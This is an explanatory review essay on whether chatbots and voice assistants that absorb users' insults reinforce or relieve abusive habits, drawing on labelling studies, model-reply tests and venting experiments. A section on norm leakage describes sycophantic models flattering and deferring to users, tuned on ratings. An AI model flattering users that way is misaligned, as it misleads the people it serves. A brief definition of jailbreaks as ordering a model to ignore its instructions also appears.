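# Do AI systems that absorb verbal abuse reinforce or relieve users' harmful patterns?

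## What it means for a machine to absorb abuse

People insult, threaten and sexually harass chatbots, voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, companion apps and robots. Researchers call any system that people talk or type to a conversational agent. For most of their history, these products have usually responded to insults by apologizing, joking or trying the task again. People disagree about whether this does the user any good. *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience*, an opinion piece by Siegel, a designer of user research at Bentley University, describes two popular views. One is that shouting at software may let users vent at something that cannot be hurt. The other is that it may rehearse a way of speaking that they later use with people. It may also have neither effect.

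In a hypothetical case, a woman asks an assistant to move her dentist's appointment to Thursday, and it moves her job interview instead. She calls it a useless piece of junk. The assistant apologizes, tries again and deletes the interview. Her next message is much more abusive, and the assistant apologizes again.

At the first insult its designers could have had it answer in quite different ways.

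| Kind of reply | What the assistant might have written | Does the help go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb | "I'm so sorry about that. Let me try again." | Yes |
| Avoid | "I'm not sure I follow. Anything else on your calendar?" | Not on the point at issue |
| Empathise | "You sound worried about that interview, and I can see why." | Usually |
| Counterattack | "You could have moved it yourself in the time that took to type." | Perhaps |
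| Set a boundary | "I'll fix this, but please don't call me names." | Yes, or on a condition |
| Withdraw softly | "Let's leave it for now. I can put it right when you're ready." | Paused |
| Disengage | "I won't continue with this." | No |
| End the chat | The application closes the conversation. | Not in that conversation |

From here on, a machine absorbs abuse if it keeps helping, or apologises, without objecting to the abuse or attaching any consequence to it. Laboratory experiments mostly compare avoidant, empathic and counterattacking replies. An empathic reply that ignores the insult also absorbs it, so a good result for empathic replies doesn't necessarily count against absorbing abuse.

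The terms for stepping back come from *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). "Hard disengagement" is an unconditional statement that the system will not continue, with no stated way back. If the reply offers to resume later or in a new thread, it is a soft withdrawal. A boundary is any explicit response to the user's tone or treatment of the system, and it can accompany either continued work or a pause. The paper also distinguishes saying that help is available from giving it. "I can help when you are ready" offers help but doesn't do the task, such as moving an appointment. These terms describe what a system writes, which may differ from what it does. A model that writes that it is leaving will normally answer the next message, and only a few deployed systems can close a chat.

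### What counts as verbal abuse

Verbal abuse here means insults, threats, and degrading or sexually harassing language aimed at the system itself. A curt command such as "Lights off" does not count because it contains no insult, even though most people would not speak to a waiter that way.

Frustration is harder to distinguish from abuse. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had eight gender-studies students label 6,837 messages that users had sent to three conversational agents. The scale ran from non-abusive, through ambiguous, to three grades of abuse: impolite but still conversational, insulting and aggressive, and strongly negative with overt incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination. Some annotators read expressions like "wtf" as explicit abuse, while others saw no abuse at all. Their agreement on whether a message was abusive was 0.69, where 1 is perfect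 agreement and 0 is chance. On severity it fell to 0.46. The annotators were trained, had similar backgrounds and had discussed the guidelines together, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the messages themselves. Simple keyword filters do worse because, as Cercas Curry and colleagues point out, they flag users who are only exasperated or who swear for emphasis.

Counts of verbal abuse often also include jailbreaks and requests for toxic content, such as a racist joke, though both can be polite. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its rules, typically by ordering it to ignore its earlier instructions. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, showed that these behaviours are largely distinct from abuse of the assistant. They ran two detectors on about 1.5 million user messages from a public collection of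 2023 conversations in which people tried out and compared chatbots. One was a list of word patterns meant to catch hostility and pressure directed at the assistant, and the other was the content-moderation labels that came with the data. The word patterns flagged 31,755 messages, and the harassment and hate labels covered only about a tenth of those. Zeng and colleagues also examined 223 messages that the harassment labels had caught and the word patterns had missed, and judged 8.1% to be aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest asked it to produce something nasty about somebody else.

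Of 78 sampled messages that matched the word list's profanity patterns, only nine contained profanity directed at the assistant. After correcting for such errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. This figure includes jailbreaks and sexual solicitation, which made up about half of the messages the word list correctly flagged.

The distinction matters a good deal for the question of reinforcement. Someone who types a jailbreak wants an output, which a refusal withholds, but someone who calls an assistant junk after it has lost an interview may only want it to work.

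Studies of sexual harassment define abuse even more broadly. Their test phrases include "Are you gay?" and "You're pretty", which many users would not consider abusive. This affects how one interprets the history of the assistants' replies.

### From "I'd blush if I could" to "I won't respond to that"

In 2017, six years after Apple released Siri widely, the Quartz journalist Leah Fessler tested how Siri, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home responded to sexualised insults, comments and demands. She repeated them to see whether the replies became firmer. When she said "You're a bitch", Siri first answered "I'd blush if I could", Alexa replied "Well, thanks for the feedback", and Google Home apologised for not understanding. Siri did say "Stop" in response to "You're hot" or "You're sexy", but only at the eighth repetition. To check that this was not a general response to repetition,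 Fessler repeatedly told Siri that it was a giraffe, and it did not tell her to stop.

Amazon defended Alexa's mild replies as a choice. Its spokesperson told Quartz that they discourage insults "without taking on a snarky tone". Fessler wanted a much blunter reply, with a statement that the harassment was unacceptable and a link to advice on how to talk about sex.

*#MeToo*, a 2018 paper by Cercas Curry and Rieser, reported a broader test. They based 35 prompts on what real customers had said to a chatbot in a university competition, and tried them on eleven general-purpose systems and six adult-only bots. Of the 689 replies, about 40% were nonsensical, a category that includes silence, search results and "I don't know", and about 6% were polite refusals. The commercial assistants mostly failed to answer or said they didn't understand, though Siri most often told the user off when insulted,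 which doesn't fit its reputation from the year before. Systems trained on large bodies of text sometimes returned the insults. They also gave replies that read as flirtation, as did a model that Cercas Curry and Rieser had trained on text filtered for profanity. They concluded that the flirtation lay partly in how people read an innocent-looking answer, such as "What shows do you prefer" after a remark about pornography.

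West, Kraut and Chew (2019) made the Siri line famous by using it as the title of a report prepared by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. By April 2019 Siri had changed its answer to "I don't know how to respond to that", and Alexa met some sexual questions with "I'm not going to respond to that". West and colleagues credit the Quartz test and a petition with some 17,000 signatures with helping to bring about the change. But they objected that the assistants, which would now end or redirect an offensive exchange, very rarely called the language inappropriate. They attribute this partly to a commercial rule at Amazon that Alexa should not upset customers. Their larger complaint was that a female-sounding helper that answers every command, whatever its tone, teaches people that women are there to oblige and will put up with poor treatment.

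Voice assistants' replies to insults continued to get firmer. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* repeated part of the Quartz test in July 2020. Siri now said "I won't respond to that" to the insult that had once made it "blush". Cortana said "Moving on", Alexa made a dismissive noise, and Google Assistant said "Please don't talk to me that way". Brookings fairly describes all four replies as more definitely negative, but only Google Assistant's clearly sets a boundary. The others decline the remark without saying what was wrong with it. Alexa and Google Assistant still said thanks when told "You're pretty".

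Today's chatbots have no common default response to abuse. In July 2026 Guey and colleagues gave eight language models 48 scripted conversations each, in English and Chinese, in which a user asks for harmless help and moves over five messages from a neutral request to sustained personal abuse. At the last message, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the conversation over in 24 cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never did so and always said it remained available, but it stepped back from the task in 42 cases and did visible work in only seven. xAI's Grok 4.5 did visible work in 44 cases and objected to the user's tone in three quarters of its replies.

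Absorption still occurs. The published counts imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro neither stepped back nor objected in at least 19 of its 48 final replies. All these numbers are somewhat uncertain, because other language models classified the replies and matched human coders less well on soft withdrawal than on hard disengagement. The models were also tested through a developer interface, and a consumer app may give the same model instructions that change how it responds.

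### Four outcomes

None of this work shows how the replies affect users. Fessler typed the insults herself, Cercas Curry and Rieser supplied their own prompts, and Guey and colleagues used scripts, so the tests included no angry users whose tempers could be measured.

"Reinforce or relieve" also covers several questions that need different evidence. The most immediate is how angry the user is some minutes later, which researchers usually measure by asking the user. Another is whether the user becomes abusive again in the same conversation, called re-offence, which researchers can check in the transcript. Later abuse of machines is harder to study because researchers have to track the same user across conversations. Critics worry most about how the user treats people, which researchers cannot measure from chat logs.

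The woman with the lost interview might score differently on each. Swearing at the assistant could leave her calmer, but its apologies could also teach her that swearing has no consequences, and she might open with an insult next week. A firm reply might irritate her but still stop the insults. If the application closed the chat, the abuse in that conversation would necessarily end, but that wouldn't show how she speaks to the dentist's receptionist an hour later.

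Writers on the subject easily move from one of these outcomes to another. Siegel cites studies in which people encouraged to express anger became more aggressive toward others, and infers that abusing virtual assistants could affect how people treat other beings, though the essay asks for more research. The inference may be right, but a study of venting does not by itself show that a habit formed on a machine carries over to people. Cercas Curry and Rieser face the same difficulty when they discuss how to curb abuse. They cite one study in which telling users off failed to curb abuse of on-screen characters in teaching software, and another in which it worked against hate speech on Twitter. They call the evidence inconsistent, but the results might equally differ because the studies dealt with different behaviour toward different targets.

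Researchers also often measure whether onlookers approve of a reply, which is different from all four. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) had 472 online workers rate replies to sexual harassment by whether they would be acceptable at work. Polite refusal was rated highest, and flirting and retaliation lowest. These ratings are useful to a company choosing a house style, but they don't show which reply stops abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge this and argue that finding out requires testing replies on real users.

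### Experiments, associations and effect sizes

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to treatments, such as an apologetic assistant or a firm one. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in temper, age and everything else, so a clear difference between them afterwards can be attributed to the treatment. An association is weaker evidence of cause, because it shows only that two things occur together more often than expected by chance, without establishing why.

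Zeng and colleagues found that, within conversations, users were more likely to turn hostile in the message after an assistant apologised. This held in 20 of 23 models. The apology may not cause the hostility, because a failed task could prompt both the apology and the user's anger. When whole models were compared, those that apologised more drew less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Neither pattern shows how an apology affects the person who reads it.

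Experiments also differ in how they score anger or aggression, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The standardised effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores typically spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the workplace ratings, polite refusal averaged 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving no answer averaged 0.445. Individual ratings spread by about 0.18, so d is roughly 0.2, and anyone looking at single ratings would hardly notice the gap. Flirtation averaged 0.344, so the d between it and polite refusal is about 0.7. The sign of d depends only on the order of subtraction, so a negative d can mean less anger in one paper and more in another.

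## Why tolerating abuse might relieve it, reinforce it or do neither

Suppose the woman whose assistant deleted her interview keeps using it and swears at it whenever it fails, and it apologises every time. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms by which this could affect her. These mechanisms conflict less than the popular argument suggests, because most of them apply to only some of the four outcomes.

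| Proposed mechanism | Anger minutes later | Re-offence in the same conversation | Later abuse of machines | Treatment of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger uses it up | Lower | Less | Less, until anger builds up again | Better |
| The machine takes abuse meant for a person | No prediction | No prediction | More | Better |
| Abuse gets results | No prediction | More | More | No change, unless it works on people too |
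| Abuse becomes a habit | No prediction | Little change | More | Worse where the setting is similar |
| People judge themselves by what they do | Possibly higher | More | More | Worse, if they decide they are rude in general |
| Manners learned with AI pass into talk between people | No prediction | No prediction | More curtness | Worse |
| People keep separate rules for machines | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No change |

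### Anger as pressure

According to the catharsis hypothesis, expressing anger discharges it and so lowers later anger and aggression. The hypothesis's modern form goes back to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who in Vienna in the 1890s described treating patients by having them recall a distressing event and express the feeling attached to it. They thought that the memory of an insult keeps its force unless the person responds to the insult, if only in words. Later writers simplified this into a hydraulic model, in which frustration adds to a store of anger, restraint keeps it under pressure, and an outburst releases some of it.

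If the hydraulic picture is right, swearing should leave the woman less angry in her next message, in tomorrow's session and with the dentist's receptionist. The assistant's reply hardly matters, because the relief comes from her outburst. The picture therefore supports letting her finish, but it doesn't support an apology from the assistant or rule out an objection afterwards. It is also the easiest of these mechanisms to test, because it predicts that anger will fall within minutes, and experiments on venting have generally not found such a fall.

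Another argument for relief does not assume that people store up anger. In 1939 the Yale psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues proposed that people who cannot safely attack whoever frustrated them turn on a safer target. Freud had earlier quoted a remark that the first man to throw a word of abuse at his enemy instead of a spear founded civilisation. Directing the abuse at a chatbot would go further than replacing spears with words, because the abuse would no longer reach anybody.

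Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, compared attacking a social robot, one that engages with people socially, to playing contact sports and violent video games. Such sports and games confine aggression to a setting with its own rules, where only people who have agreed to the risk get hurt. Sweeney suggested that they may do some good as a "safe pressure release", and that attacking a robot might do the same or might help people understand their own aggression. This was a conjecture, and Sweeney cited no study of robots to support it.

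Substitution also protects people only if the user would otherwise have abused someone. That is plausible for a man who comes home from a row with his manager and shouts at a smart speaker instead of his children. It is much less plausible for the woman with the lost interview, because the assistant caused her anger and she would have had nobody to shout at without the assistant.

### Abuse that pays

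The best-known argument that tolerating abuse reinforces it comes from operant learning, a theory B. F. Skinner began developing in the 1930s. In this theory, a consequence reinforces a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely to recur. The woman's assistant fails, she insults it, and it apologises and tries again. If the new attempt works, or if she enjoys the apology, she should be more likely to insult it next time.

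However, help that follows an insult favours insults over civility only if insults get more help than civility does:

advantage of abuse = P(help | abuse) − P(help | civil request)

Abuse gives users an advantage if it makes the system more likely to help them. If an assistant corrects its mistakes on seven second attempts out of ten, whatever the user's tone, that advantage is zero. It is positive if the system tries harder or offers a refund when someone swears, and negative if the system helps only if the user's language improves. A system that absorbs abuse may therefore be rewarding it or just not penalizing it. Rewarding abuse should teach people to swear at machines. Not penalizing it shouldn't, though it also does nothing to discourage someone who has another reason to swear.

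Users may misjudge how much insults help. The woman swears only after a failure, and second attempts often succeed, so she will often see an insult followed by a success and never learn what a civil message would have achieved. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at regular intervals, regardless of their behaviour, came to repeat what they had been doing when the food arrived. Behaviour that is rewarded only occasionally also tends to persist longer once the rewards stop, so a user whose insults have worked one time in four may take longer to give them up than one whose insults have always worked.

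Relief can also reinforce abuse. If swearing ends an unpleasant feeling, the relief makes swearing more likely to recur. Learning theorists call this negative reinforcement, where "negative" means that something unpleasant goes away. The woman could therefore feel better after each outburst and become more abusive over the year because of that relief.

Habit works somewhat differently, in that a familiar setting comes to trigger a response with little thought, and the response can persist after the reward has gone. If she has sworn at fifty failed requests, she may swear at the fifty-first without deciding to. But the trigger is specific, in her case an error in a chat window, so the habit should carry over to her dealings with people mainly in similar settings. A likely one is a customer-service chat that passes from a bot to a human employee in the same window.

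*Rudeness without reckoning* (2025), an essay on Cambridge University Press' blog, makes a related argument about missing practice. It argues that small daily moments of discomfort keep people civil, and that an AI that tolerates rudeness provides none. This would apply even if users gained nothing from the abuse. But the argument depends on people getting much of their practice from machines, and someone who spends the rest of the day with colleagues and family still has plenty of people to correct them.

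The last mechanism on this side is self-perception. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly learn their own attitudes by observing their behavior, as an outsider would, especially when they are unsure what they feel. After a minute of swearing, the woman may conclude that she must be furious, which would make her angrier. She may also conclude that she is the sort of person who talks like that. Such inferences are weaker when people can attribute their behavior to the situation, and she can easily attribute hers to talking to a machine. So self-perception could make her ruder to everybody, or it could only confirm her view that software doesn't deserve politeness.

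### Norm leakage

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed recent account of how machine manners could affect people. It reverses a long-standing idea in the study of computers. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply to machines the social rules they use with one another. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer tutor more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as though to spare its feelings.

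People seem to extend reciprocity to machines as well. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024), 24 students each sat beside an experimenter who was polite or rude to a robot waiter. The students generally disliked a rude robot but commonly found its rudeness fairer when the customer had been rude first. An assistant that apologises for being insulted departs from this expectation.

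In the Stanford account, people learn manners from each other and apply them to computers. Gu and colleagues propose that the influence now also runs the other way, with conversational habits learned with AI affecting how people talk to and judge each other. They call this norm leakage. They expect more of it as chatbots become more like human partners, because research on other behaviour suggests that habits spread more easily between settings that people see as similar.

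The proposed process is a loop. A user types terse commands because the system responds quickly and helpfully whether or not anyone says please. The system answers with deference, flattery and agreement the user has not earned, which researchers call sycophancy. The user finds that bluntness works and never needs an apology, so it becomes a habit, and some of it spills over into conversations with people. Training can strengthen the loop because companies tune models on people's ratings of their replies. If raters prefer agreeable replies, the models become more deferential and give the next user even less resistance.

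Norm leakage is a hypothesis that rests mainly on short experiments in which people judged others more harshly or cooperated with them less after dealing with an AI. The longest study that Gu and colleagues use lasted four weeks and linked heavier AI use with less socialising, but it had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot show that AI use was the cause. Gu and colleagues say that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They also mention that some users may practise patience with AI, and that messaging apps were making people brief and direct anyway.

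This account also doesn't fully cover verbal abuse, because the loop it describes starts with curtness rather than insults. Curtness seems more likely than insults to carry over to how users treat people, since most people know they shouldn't call a receptionist a piece of junk, but far fewer notice that they have stopped saying please. A model's sycophancy also doesn't determine whether it absorbs abuse. It might politely tell a user that he is wrong about everything and still not object when he calls it names, or it might flatter him until he swears and then end the conversation.

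As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose that AI systems keep social boundaries. A system would respond to blunt commands neutrally, not as a servant. It would answer demeaning messages calmly and assertively instead of silently complying, say when a request is uncivil, and stay respectful without flattering the user. It would also make clear that it is a machine, especially when handing the user over to a human. They suggest that voices and interfaces that don't sound or look human might also help.

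These proposals rest on two different ideas. Having the assistant object to insults applies the rules of human conversation, so that any habit users carry over to people is a decent one. Marking the assistant as a machine is meant to stop habits from carrying over. The two may conflict, since an assistant that objects to insults probably seems more like a person, and on this theory that resemblance helps habits carry over. Gu and colleagues accept that their remedy could have unintended effects and ask for experiments on it.

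### Separate rules for separate settings

People already behave differently in different places without much confusion. A man who swears all through a football match can sit silently through his daughter's school concert, and most bilingual children know which grandmother speaks which language. Learning theorists call this discrimination. When an act brings rewards in one setting and penalties in another, people learn to use the differences between the settings to judge when to do it. The woman with the assistant has decades of evidence about how people react to her insults, and an apologetic machine adds evidence only about how machines react.

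This account and norm leakage predict opposite effects of experience. Gu and colleagues suggest that small changes could accumulate and heavy users may show stronger effects. If people are learning to tell the settings apart, heavy users should get better at it, and any carry-over should be largest among newcomers. A twenty-minute experiment cannot distinguish the two because everyone in it is at about the same stage.

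Sweeney offers a reason why people who knowingly abuse a machine might not carry that behaviour over to people. In what Sweeney calls fictional dualism, people treat a social robot as a mechanical object with a made-up character laid over it. They may feel real pity when it seems to suffer, as they do for characters in a film, but they laugh at their own tears minutes after the film ends. Parents do not teach their children to hit people by hitting a crashed laptop. Sweeney also cites a 2021 study in which children did not appear to carry ways of talking they had practised with artificial agents into their conversations with people.

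Sweeney's examples are mostly physical, and they fit verbal abuse less well. Skill at the video game Guitar Hero doesn't teach anyone the guitar, because pressing buttons is a different action from playing notes. Wrestling a robot lacks the warmth, sweat and blood of wrestling a person. But typing an insult to a chatbot is exactly the same action as typing it to a colleague, with the same words on the same keyboard and no physical contact in either case. The only difference left is that the user knows nobody will read the message and be hurt. That may well be enough to stop the habit from carrying over to people.

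The words themselves may also matter. In a debate about sex robots, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that abusing a robot encourages abuse of women only if it represents abuse of a woman. The gendered insult that Fessler tried on Siri is one that people use on women, whereas "piece of junk" is normally an insult for an object. If Sparrow is right, sexual abuse of a female-sounding assistant carries more risk than rage at its mistakes, and counting both simply as "abuse" would hide the difference.

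### Kant's old dog

Long before chatbots, philosophers debated whether cruelty to one target carries over to others. In lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant considered a man who shoots his dog because it has become too old to work. Kant held that the man does not wrong the dog, because only beings capable of rational self-government can be owed duties. But he thought the man damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

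Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, applied this to machines. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether robotic companions should have limited legal protection similar to laws against animal abuse. The proposal does not require that robots feel anything. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, lays out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

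1. People who regularly mistreat lifelike robots become more likely to mistreat people.
2. People ought to avoid what makes them more likely to mistreat people.
3. So they ought to avoid mistreating lifelike robots.

Hardly anyone disputes the moral claim in the middle of the argument. The argument depends on its opening claim, which is a prediction about behaviour. Flattery defends this prediction as plausible but accepts that it is an empirical claim, and says that no study known at the time showed a causal link between treating robots badly and treating people badly.

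Darling supported the prediction by citing a link between animal abuse and child abuse, which reporting laws in many American states reflect. Sweeney replied that this is only a correlation. An aggressive man may hit both his dog and his son without either habit causing the other. The inference is even weaker for robots, because people believe that a dog yelps from pain but don't believe this of a robot.

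Flattery has a good answer to that last point, which is that people's moral reactions often don't depend on what they believe. In a workshop that Darling ran, groups played with toy robot dinosaurs for about 45 minutes and were then told to destroy them. Everybody refused, though nobody thought the toys could suffer. People also protested online when the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog. Flattery worries that people who regularly override such reactions may weaken them, and they need those reactions when dealing with other people.

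This shows that the reactions exist, but not that they wear down. The argument also fits some machines better than others, because it concerns people who learn to ignore signs of distress. The dinosaurs and the robot dog behaved as if in distress, while a text assistant that answers an insult with "Let me try that again" shows no distress. By this reasoning, a machine that cried or pleaded and then carried on working would be worse for its user than one that stayed bland. Flattery concludes more broadly that anyone who accepts the Kantian argument has some reason to avoid building lifelike robots.

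*Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, applies the case to chatbots. It starts with BadClaude, a joke program that lets users crack an animated whip across the window of Anthropic's Claude, interrupting the model and ordering it to hurry. Regev laughed at it, then became uneasy for the people using it rather than for the machine. The essay's case for politeness rests on the claim that people are "notoriously bad at compartmentalizing", so it holds even if AI feels nothing.

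Regev's evidence for that claim is thin. Regev cites the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer, who mutilated a dog years before he killed a man, but grants that the first act did not directly cause the second. Regev's other example is a child who learns to swear at school and lets a word slip at dinner. This does happen, but most children who swear at school do not swear at most dinners, as one would expect if they keep separate rules for school and home and sometimes make mistakes.

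One objection is that people once made the same prediction about violent video games. Regev concedes that research has not tied games to violent behaviour, but argues that players have no relationship with the characters they shoot, whereas people confide in chatbots and ask them for advice. Closeness may well matter, but this argument applies better to companion apps than to calendar assistants. Sweeney goes further in defence of games, citing research in which adolescents who play them have better mental health and closer families. Those findings are also correlations, so Sweeney's objection to Darling applies to them too.

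Research on games is also less reassuring about insults than about shootings. Flattery notes that a range of studies link violent games to increased aggression, while others find no link. This unsettled question is the relevant one for verbal abuse, because an insult is a mild form of aggression.

Concern for people can also lead to the opposite advice. In *How to dehumanize AI chatbots*, Elgan (2026) repeats a warning first made in 2018, that children who must say please to Alexa may grow up with the intuition that software has feelings. Elgan also cites a 2024 survey in which 17% of American adults believed that sentient AI already existed and 38% were unsure. This objection applies more strongly to an assistant that claims to be hurt than to one that says only that it won't respond to insults. The kind of boundaries Gu and colleagues propose need not mention feelings.

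### Bad for character, whatever follows

Some critics object to robot abuse for reasons that don't depend on its later effects. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) describes a discussion in which Tim Davies, of Harvard's Berkman Center, suggested that Darling's argument was really virtue ethics, which asks what sort of person one should be. When a woman once told Darling that she wouldn't mind torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person, Darling said yes.

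Many people without philosophical training reason in the same way. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants who considered the abuse of a spider-like robot argued about property and whether the robot could feel. With a two-legged robot, they discussed the abuser's character, and one called it a moral failing to bully something that can't fight back. A participant in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) said that the abuser's "inner bully" was showing. Another comment was that anyone who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too.

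That comment is about what abuse reveals about a person, not its effect on them. If cruel people are cruel to everything, those who abuse chatbots will also tend to abuse people, but changing the chatbot's replies would not make them kinder. A survey that found that the same people tend to do both would fit this explanation just as well as Kant's.

*Robot Rights?* (2020) argues against giving robots rights but also objects to treating them as slaves. It draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Nobody received a shock, but some volunteers were badly shaken by what they had done. The paper argues that robot slavery, similarly, could harm only the slave owner, or perhaps society at large. One weakness of the comparison is that Milgram's volunteers thought their victim was real, while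 chatbot users usually know they aren't abusing a person.

The virtue argument can also make a testable prediction. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. If abusing a chatbot is bad because it trains a cruel character, the cruelty should eventually appear elsewhere in the user's behaviour. A stricter version holds that enjoying humiliating something that talks like a person is already a fault, even in someone who is kind to everybody else. No experiment could refute that, but it gives the designer of an assistant little guidance, since the user's fault is the same whether the assistant apologises, objects or closes the chat.

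## Experiments on venting anger

Psychologists have tested the catharsis hypothesis since the 1950s. They usually insult volunteers, let only some of them vent, and then measure how angry all the volunteers feel or how harshly they treat someone when given the chance.

In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Bushman describes one of the earliest experiments on venting anger, which R. H. Hornberger published in 1959. An accomplice of the experimenter insulted each volunteer, and half the volunteers then hammered nails for ten minutes. Afterwards, all of them had a chance to criticise the person who had insulted them, and those who had hammered were more hostile than those who had not.

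### The punching bag

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Bushman had 600 students write a paragraph defending their view on abortion. Each got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", attributed to a fictitious fellow student. A third of the students then put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound bag for as long as they liked, while looking at a photograph of the supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another third hit the same bag while looking at a picture of someone exercising and thinking about getting fit. The rest sat quietly for two minutes while the experimenter pretended to fix a computer.

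The students rated their anger from 1 to 5 on each of 15 adjectives, such as "furious". They also played a reaction-time game against the supposed critic in which the winner of each round blasted the loser with noise. Bushman measured aggression by the loudness and length of the blasts the students chose.

| What the students did after the insult | Anger (15 to 75) | Aggression (average student = 0) |
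|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |

The students who thought about the critic while punching had the highest scores, whereas the catharsis hypothesis predicts they would have the lowest. Bushman compared venting to putting out a fire with petrol, which is rather strong for a difference of three and a half points. The effect size (d) for anger between these students and those who sat quietly was 0.31, so a randomly chosen student from the first group would be angrier than one from the second about 59 times in 100.

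Hitting the bag did no clear harm by itself either. The students who thought about fitness scored between the other groups on both measures, but were not reliably angrier or more aggressive than those who sat still. They also hit the bag more often than the students who thought about the critic (about 128 times versus 112), so exertion doesn't explain the result. Dwelling on the insult may have done the damage, but Bushman could not check this directly because no group sat still and thought about the critic.

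Other experiments that Bushman reviews suggest that dwelling on an insult, or rumination, keeps anger going. In one, students read about a professor treating a student unfairly and imagined being that student. Those who then wrote for 20 minutes about their feelings and themselves ended up angrier than those who wrote about topics like the layout of the local post office. In another, people who solved maths problems after an insult were less aggressive toward the person who had insulted them. Rumination also seems to make people more aggressive toward bystanders. Researchers provoked people, then got some to brood and distracted others. Those who brooded were later more aggressive toward someone who merely fumbled a task. In one version of the experiment, they brooded for eight hours.

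Bushman explains these results with a theory by the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, who proposed that memory links aggressive thoughts to one another and to angry feelings and urges, so that activating one tends to activate the rest. On this view, someone who vents is practising aggression and will be more prone to it for a while afterwards.

If the theory is right, the subject of a user's message matters as much as its rudeness. The woman whose assistant deleted her job interview from her calendar has to think about the deletion to write an insult about it. Restoring the interview would give her something else to think about.

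### Why people enjoy it anyway

Many people believe in catharsis. In a 1995 survey cited by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, more than two-thirds agreed that aggressive sports and similar activities are a good way to get rid of aggressive urges. On a scale from 1 to 10, the men in Bushman's study rated their enjoyment of the punching bag at 6.1 and the women at 5.0. Students who had thought about the critic enjoyed it about as much as those who had thought about fitness, yet they came away angrier, and in no better a mood, than students who had only sat there. Similarly, people who report that swearing at Siri felt good may have enjoyed it but be mistaken in thinking it calmed them down.

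Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack had earlier tested whether believing in catharsis makes it work. *Despite Popular Myth That "Venting" Reduces Anger, There Is No Scientific Basis*, a press text on their 1999 study, describes two experiments. In one, 360 students read a fake newspaper article that either recommended venting anger on an inanimate object or debunked the idea. Among students the researchers had also angered, those who read the recommendation were more eager to hit a punching bag.

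The other experiment used 700 different students, each insulted by an unseen partner. Some of them then hit a bag for two minutes, according to the *Washington Post* report *"Blowing Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger* (Colburn, 1999). Everyone then played the noise-blast game, either against that partner or against an innocent one. The students who had hit the bag chose louder and longer blasts. Among those who had read an article before hitting it, students whose article favoured venting were more aggressive than students whose article opposed it. If catharsis worked as a placebo, the students who believed in it should have benefited most. Bushman, Baumeister and Stack called the advice a self-defeating prophecy, because it led people to try an activity that then didn't help them.

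In 2001 Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips tested whether people keep venting anger, even though it fails, because they want to improve their mood. They persuaded some people of the value of venting and then had somebody criticise them insultingly. These people responded more aggressively than others did, unless they had taken a pill that they were told would freeze their mood for a while. This suggests that they lashed out to feel better. People who habitually express their anger showed the same pattern.

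Lashing out sometimes makes people feel better. GoodTherapy's *The Cathartic Effect of Aggression* summarizes work published in 2013 by Konrad Bresin and Kathryn Gordon, in which volunteers received negative feedback and then retaliated verbally. Those who retaliated against the person who gave the feedback became much less angry than those who took it out on somebody neutral. GoodTherapy presents this as support for catharsis, but the volunteers whose anger fell were also more likely to be aggressive in a later experiment, which is the opposite of what the catharsis hypothesis predicts.

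Negative reinforcement, in which relief rewards the outburst, fits the whole pattern better. But Bresin and Gordon's evidence on the later aggression is only correlational, because they didn't randomly assign volunteers to feel relieved. People who find aggression soothing may have been more aggressive to begin with.

### What 154 studies add up to

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies, with 184 independent samples and 10,189 participants. It converted their results into one unit, Hedges's g, and averaged them. Hedges's g is d with a correction for small samples. A negative g means that people were less angry, hostile or aggressive after an activity than before it, or than a group that did not do it.

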